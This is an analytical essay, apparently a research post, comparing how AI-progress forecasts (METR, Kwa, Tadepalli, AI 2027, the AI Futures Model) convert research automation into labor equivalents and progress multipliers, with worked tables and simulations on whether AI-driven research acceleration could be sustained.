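| AI does 26% of the work on its own | 1.35 | 1.18 times | 1.12 times |
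| Code output, with Rush's discounts | 1.6 | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| Code output, Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| METR's 80%, if research compute grew with labor | 2.1 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| METR's 80%, if research compute kept to its old trend | 3.8 | 2.08 | 1.72 |

Kwa's 2.5 is close to the 2.1 that follows from Tadepalli's argument, although one comes from counting code and the other from benchmark scores. Kwa compares Anthropic with 2021–2024, but METR compares it with March 2024 to October 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI. If that help multiplied their labor by 1.3, as METR's survey respondents estimated for March 2025, Kwa's figure becomes 1.9 on METR's baseline, which is still close to 2.1 but half of 3.8.

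Kwa's estimate also covers only one spring quarter, while METR's covers a year in which the labor equivalent was probably rising throughout. By Kwa's method, it would have been 1.6 at the end of 2025 and 2.4 in early 2026. The average for the year could therefore be close to 2.5 if the rise continued after June.

The agreement might depend on Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55. To test this, the next table gives the labor equivalent that METR's figures imply for labor exponents across his range of 0.3 to 0.7, with the compute exponent set so that the two sum to 1.

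| Labor exponent | Research compute kept to its old trend | Research compute grew with labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11 | 2.1 |
| 0.55 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

The last column stays the same because the two exponents add up to 1 in every row. If they added up to 0.8, the lowest total that Kwa considers in METR's note, the 2.1 would become 2.5. The agreement between code and benchmarks therefore holds with other exponents, but only if research compute grew in step with labor. Anthropic has published nothing that confirms this.

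If research compute stayed on its old trend, a labor exponent of about 0.8, which is above Greenblatt's range, would match Kwa's central estimate of 2.5. An exponent of 0.7 would match the 2.83 that Kwa gets before any discounts. With an exponent of 0.3, METR's figures would require more than four times as much labor as Kwa's central estimate, and either the code or the benchmarks would have to be seriously misleading.

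Agreement is also easier to find because the benchmark figures are uncertain, so a close match between the central figures is weak evidence that either is right. Even with research compute growing in step, METR's confidence interval allows labor equivalents from 1.6 to 3.2, which includes both Rush's estimate and Kwa's highest adjustments that don't count help with other work.

The estimate from the automated share is below that whole range. It would reach 2.1 if AI also made people about 1.5 times as fast at the 74% of the work they still do, and 3.8 if AI made them 2.8 times as fast. The 1.8-times speedup in METR's pilot is between those values, but it compares two models on a single task. Anthropic could estimate the missing speedup by giving some researchers an older model for a random selection of their ordinary tasks, and repeating this for several generations of models.

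## Can labor equivalents make the two kinds of model comparable?

One forecaster starts from the automated task share and works forward to a labor equivalent. Another starts from a progress multiplier and works back to one. If both arrive at the same number, they appear to agree, but that conclusion depends on three premises:

- Research tasks affect progress only through one total of research labor.
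- Both models use the same baseline and the same kind of equivalent.
- The exchange rates stay fixed, so the same improvement in AI adds the same amount of research labor in both models, now and later.

### One total of research labor

The usual equation for progress has a single term for research labor, R. Tadepalli objects to counting researchers as if they were interchangeable, but tasks in his model still affect progress only through R, which he calculates with his own formula. Cunningham and colleagues go further and combine people, AI researchers and experiment compute into one measure of research effort. This lets them use the record of human research to predict the effects of AI research, assuming both improve software in the same way.

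The assumption fails if AI can improve only some parts of the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, whose total compute use is the sum of what each process uses. Suppose each uses half of the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The whole system becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and making that process a hundred times as efficient would still leave the overall gain just under twofold. If researchers had instead made both processes 3.2 times as efficient, the whole system would have become 3.2 times as efficient. Two laboratories with equal research labor could therefore progress at different rates if one of them relies on AI with narrower skills. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with choosing a model's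 architecture.

Better judgment causes a different problem. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) answer critics who say that if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can't become more than ten times faster. They imagine an AI system that is worse than people at running experiments but far better at choosing them. If running experiments took half of researchers' time, then under Amdahl's law research could at most double in speed. But if the AI chose experiments that were three times as valuable, progress could triple without anyone running more of them.

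An AI system that makes better choices can raise the value of all the other research work. It still has a labor equivalent, because some human workforce might match its results, but that equivalent can't be calculated from only the share of tasks the system automates.

### The staff in the baseline

In their forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland define the progress multiplier as the number of weeks a company without any AI from after 2024 would need to match one week of software progress made with current AI. This company may still use such AI in what they call a "static role", such as generating training data or being the subject of an experiment, but not to choose or carry out experiments.

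They also warn that the multiplier applies to the staff the leading company would have had if AI had not automated any research and hiring had followed its past trend, not to its current staff. Suppose the company has 4,000 researchers but would have had 8,000 on that trend. AI worth ten times the projected staff is then worth 80,000 researchers, or 20 times the actual staff. METR's formula, L/(1 − f), starts from the actual 4,000, so forecasters using the two baselines could give multipliers that differ by a factor of two for the same AI at the same company.

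The difference between serial and parallel equivalents matters even more at high multipliers. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, a multiplier of 5 corresponds to a serial equivalent of 19 and, at a λ of 0.7, a parallel equivalent of 65.

### Translating the *AI 2027* multipliers

*AI 2027* has four milestones, and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave each a multiplier for software progress. A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the best engineers, but much faster and in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best researchers. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than any person at research, and artificial superintelligence is far better at every kind of mental work.

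The table converts these multipliers to labor equivalents using an exponent of 0.55 and a λ of 0.7. It also gives the smallest automated share that could produce each equivalent, based on the ceiling in Tadepalli's formula. These shares are minimums because they assume unlimited AI labor.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Serial equivalent | Parallel equivalent | Minimum share, σ = 0 | Minimum share, σ = 0.5 |
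|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 19 | 65 | 98.5% | 88% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 350 | 4,300 | 99.98% | 98.5% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 23,000 | 1.7 million | over 99.9999% | 99.92% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | 1 million | 375 million | over 99.9999% | 99.995% |

The result for the superhuman coder doesn't fit the description in *AI 2027*. The system automates coding and leaves most decisions about experiments to people. If coding took half of researchers' time, as Kwa assumed for Anthropic, the automated share would be 50%. At a σ of 0.5, unlimited AI labor would be equivalent to only four times the staff, and software progress would be 1.7 times as fast. A forecaster who works from task shares could therefore accept everything *AI 2027* says about the superhuman coder's abilities and still expect only a third of the speedup it forecasts.

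The gap comes from what Kokotajlo and Lifland think cheap coding would do for experiments. They estimated the multiplier from five guesses:

| Effect of a superhuman coder | Factor |
|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the most promising project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 |
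| Blind spots that all copies share | 0.8 to 1 |

The four gains multiply to 5.8, but the final figure was 5. All four come from getting more out of the same experiment compute. In models that use task shares, such gains can come only through the labor exponent, which is the same for coding as for other research labor. Translating the results into labor equivalents therefore shows that the two kinds of model disagree about how well coding can make up for scarce compute.

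The required share also depends heavily on the exchange rates. The next table repeats the calculation for a multiplier of 5, and its first column gives the exponent on the number of researchers. An exponent of 0.25 fits Kwa's ranges, 0.385 is Greenblatt's 0.55 multiplied by a λ of 0.7, and 0.55 applies if researchers never duplicate one another's work.

| Exponent on headcount | Parallel equivalent | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
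|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 625 | 99.8% | 96% | 92% | 67% |
| 0.385 | 65 | 98.5% | 88% | 80% | 51% |
| 0.55 | 19 | 95% | 77% | 68% | 39% |

A multiplier of 5 is therefore compatible with any minimum share from 39% to 99.8%, so we can infer very little from the multiplier alone about how much of the work AI does.

Converting a described workforce into a multiplier works better. The superhuman AI researcher's 30 copies per human researcher, each 30 times as fast, are worth a 324-fold gain in speed at a λ of 0.7, which Greenblatt's exponent turns into a multiplier of 24. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached almost the same figure, 26, in a different way:

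- Making everyone 30 times as fast speeds up software progress 7 times.
- Adding 30 times as many researchers contributes another factor of 3.
- Raising everyone to the level of the best contributes a factor of 2.5.
- The loss of diversity, because the copies are so alike, takes away about half.

Their factor of 7 for speed corresponds to an exponent of 0.57, close to Greenblatt's 0.55. Their factor of 3 for headcount corresponds to an exponent of 0.32, near the top of Kwa's range. Dividing the second exponent by the first gives an implied λ of 0.56.

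This agreement is encouraging but doesn't show that the numbers are right. The factor of 7 relies on an informal poll of six safety researchers, who estimated how much slower they would be with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland then lowered the median answer because companies' research needs more compute. The factor of 3 came from brainstorming about what extra researchers could do. Greenblatt also meant his rule for gains of less than about 30-fold, and this gain is more than ten times that.

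### The successor model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the *AI 2027* forecasts in December of that year. It calls the progress multiplier "uplift" and calculates it from labor, compute and research taste instead of setting a value for each milestone. The model has three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The modelers extrapolate METR's time horizons and guess how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's whole coding staff. They adjust the date for changes in compute and labor, and for the help that AI gives along the way.
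2. AI automates research taste, until it matches the best human researcher and makes all the others unnecessary.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers. In some simulations it reaches superintelligence within months, and in others progress fades until the company adds more compute.

The model defines some milestones directly as labor equivalents. For example, a superhuman coder is as productive as a company would be if all its coders were as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. This definition specifies number, speed and quality separately, so it is clear which kind of equivalent it means.

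Even so, the same multiplier translates differently in the successor. METR's simpler timelines model lists the settings it changed, and they imply elasticities of 0.33 between coding tasks and 0.87 between labor and experiment compute. With those elasticities, making software progress five times as fast through coding alone takes about 1,800 times the coding staff, and AI has to do at least 99.3% of the coding. This calculation also uses the model's exponent of about 0.5 on coding labor and assumes equal starting weights for labor and compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own exchange rate for headcount gives about 150 times the staff. If the effect of unlimited coding is close to a factor of 2, the low end of the modelers' range, no amount of coding would be enough for a fivefold speedup.

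Changes to these exchange rates moved the forecast by years. With median settings, the earlier model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicts it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller effect from automation before that milestone. The earlier model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Adding experiment compute to the model accounts for about one more year, slower growth in compute and staff for another, and revised parameters for the last.

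The two models also differ on what happens after AI has replaced every researcher. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of the multiplier takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the successor's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves, although doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. The modelers attribute most of this difference to how quickly AI's research taste improves, which the labor equivalent of today's AI doesn't measure.

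Models with similar dates can also disagree about how much automation speeds up progress. METR's model, which has eight parameters to the AI Futures Model's 33, gives a median date of late 2032 for automating 99% of AI research. That is about a year after the AI Futures Model's date for a superhuman coder. In METR's model, automating 99% of research is equivalent to having 100 times the staff. With a headcount exponent of 0.25, this makes software progress only 3.2 times as fast, less than *AI 2027* expected from automating coding alone. Kwa found that changing labor's share of research hardly affects his dates, because compute is growing fast enough to sustain progress either way.

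### When AI does all the research

The formula L/(1 − f) has no finite value when f is 1. Like METR's model, Tadepalli's never reaches full automation, and he says that analyzing full automation would need a different model.

When AI can do every task, the labor equivalent is still finite, because it depends on how much work the available AI can supply and no longer on the automated share. For example, the automated coder in the AI Futures Model can do all of the coding and is defined to be as productive on its own as today's human coders would be without AI. It therefore supplies the work of one coding staff, and people and AI together are worth two coding staffs, whereas L/(1 − f) would make the AI worth infinitely many coders. Forethought's definition of full automation likewise specifies the number and speed of the AI systems.

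Beyond that point, a task share can't distinguish between very different forecasts. In *AI 2027*, the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 between the superhuman and the superintelligent researcher. Only the quality of the copies changes, while their number, their speed and the 100% automated share stay the same. Kokotajlo and Lifland based this tenfold increase on a survey of eight current and former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company staffed entirely by its best people would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median people, or 3.25 times counting research taste alone. The superintelligent researcher is above the best people by twice the gap between them and the median, so Kokotajlo and Lifland squared 3.25 to get about 10.

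A parallel equivalent can express that gain only as a very large number of workers. Under the exchange rates in the first table, the superintelligent researcher is equivalent to multiplying the staff by 1.7 million, which would mean 6.8 billion people for a company of 4,000. The AI Futures Project considers the number of parallel workers a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste, which seems right at this level. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that AI may eventually make discoveries that human civilization never could, in which case no human workforce would be equivalent and the multiplier for that research would be infinite.

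Ord raises a related objection to models in which more efficient software only increases the number of AI researchers. He calls this a "labour explosion" because the researchers don't become more intelligent. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent, and presumably would where that worked better.

### Two laboratories with equal labor

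Labor equivalents can mislead a forecaster long before full automation, even when the formula, baseline and exchange rates are the same. For example, two labs might have equal staff and a σ of 0.5. Lab A's AI can do half of the research and supplies ten times as much labor as the staff. Lab B's AI can do 80% of the research but supplies only 2.64 times as much labor as the staff. Tadepalli's formula gives both labs a labor equivalent of 3.64 times the staff.

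The same improvement has very different effects in the two labs. In Lab A, all the staff already work on the tasks that AI can't do, and those tasks limit the result. In Lab B, AI labor is so scarce that 27% of the staff still work on tasks AI could do.

| Change | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Twice as much AI labor | 3.81 (up 5%) | 6.20 (up 70%) |
| Automated share up by 5 percentage points | 4.30 (up 18%) | 3.64 (no change) |
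| Eight times as much AI labor | 3.95 | 14.2 |
| Two doublings of AI's time horizon | 11.0 | 3.64 |
| Unlimited AI labor | 4.0 | 25 |

The time-horizon row uses Tadepalli's estimate that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

With an exponent of 0.55 and a λ of 0.7, halving the cost of running AI would speed up software progress by about 2% in Lab A and 23% in Lab B. A new model that could do longer tasks at the same running cost would speed up progress only in Lab A. Two forecasters who agree that AI is worth 3.64 times the staff should therefore expect the same rate of progress now, but may expect very different rates next year.

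The two forecasters could instead compare their forecasts of the labor equivalent for each future year. If those matched, the forecasters would agree about research labor. But each would need separate estimates of the share of tasks automated and the supply of AI labor to make such a forecast, so the labor equivalent can't replace those two inputs.

### Two conditions for lasting acceleration

Tadepalli finds that AI progress can keep accelerating with a fixed staff and fixed compute only if efficiency and capability both rise fast enough. Efficiency is the amount of research a given amount of compute can do on automated tasks, and it has to rise fast enough to supply more AI labor. Capability is the share of tasks that are automated, and it has to rise fast enough to relieve the people who do the rest. Any laboratory ends up like Lab A if capability rises too slowly, and like Lab B if efficiency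 does.

He measures each kind of progress by its returns, which have to be greater than 1. Efficiency returns are r, the number of doublings bought by one doubling of cumulative research effort, applied to the efficiency of running AI. Capability returns are the same figure for the ceiling on the labor equivalent. As with r, he estimates both by dividing growth rates:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research labor = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

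The rates are in natural logarithms and correspond to efficiency rising about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. For capability, he gets 3.45 by combining the growth of METR's time horizons, the 46% of that growth that comes from software, and the distribution of task lengths. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the increase in effort, but raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

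Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence.

| Conditions met | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

He warns that 49% is not the probability of lasting acceleration, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The more robust result is that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

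The evidence on that rate is poor. The estimate in his main source is based on the price of reaching a fixed score on a science test, which fell 3.22-fold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. He combines it with three estimates based on training, including one of only about 9% a year. His model also leaves out experiment compute, which could stop an acceleration even if both conditions are met. Nor does it include AI with better judgment than any person, which could start an acceleration without meeting both conditions.

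The two conditions describe where progress is heading, which may differ from what a laboratory needs today. Lab A would gain most now from a higher automated share. But if capability kept improving as fast as Tadepalli estimates, AI labor would become Lab A's main limit after about two doublings of the time horizon.

### Measuring the feedback directly

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the conversions altogether. They draw AI progress as a diagram in which each arrow shows how strongly one quantity responds to another, then multiply the strengths along each loop. For the loop that runs through AI research, progress keeps accelerating without more staff or chips if

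return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling software efficiency or training compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which gives their threshold of a roughly 15% increase in effort per point.

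The figure of 9% per point for the actual gain comes from comparing two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. Meeting the threshold over the same 16 points would have required an almost twelvefold increase in research effort.

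The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and they note that labor is only one input to research. If the fourfold gain is a serial equivalent, applying Greenblatt's exponent gives a 2.1-fold increase in research effort, or 5% per point. Also replacing the staff's estimate of 4 with Kwa's 2.5 lowers the figure to 3% per point. All three percentages are averages for the whole period, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones.

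A second method gives another reason to doubt that the loop had reached the threshold. If a company divides its budget well, the response of research effort to capability equals the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how well better models replace more copies. Cunningham and colleagues draw on older studies to put that factor at 0.15 to 0.3. A company would then have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. No public data show the actual share, though OpenAI said in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

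Direct measurement can distinguish Lab A from Lab B, which a labor equivalent can't. A 1% increase in AI labor raises research output by 0.09% in Lab A and 0.73% in Lab B, and a company could observe this effect without knowing σ or listing its tasks. The framework can also include the chips that a company buys with revenue from better models, which a labor equivalent excludes by definition. Including them requires five more estimates, most of which nobody has made with any precision.

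However, each measurement describes only the response to a small change from the current position. If Lab B assumed that its response would stay at 0.73, it would expect AI labor of 100 times its staff to bring its labor equivalent to 51. Tadepalli's formula gives 22, because the tasks that only people can do become the main limit as AI labor grows. Tadepalli's model makes more assumptions about tasks so that it can predict how the response changes and make better use of historical data, but its predictions will be wrong if those assumptions are wrong.

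The most important measurement, how much an increase in capability speeds up algorithmic progress, is missing. In a METR note on the paper, two of its coauthors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call this relationship the most uncertain and describe their figures as "very loose". They use the gain that staff reported instead, but that is itself an estimate of AI's labor equivalent, so it has all the same problems of baseline and kind.

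Companies could collect some of the data with little effort by asking research managers, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. If a manager expected 1.2 times the progress from doubling the researchers, the implied headcount exponent would be 0.26, close to the value that fits Kwa's ranges. An answer of 1.3 would imply 0.38, close to Greenblatt's exponent with a λ of 0.7.
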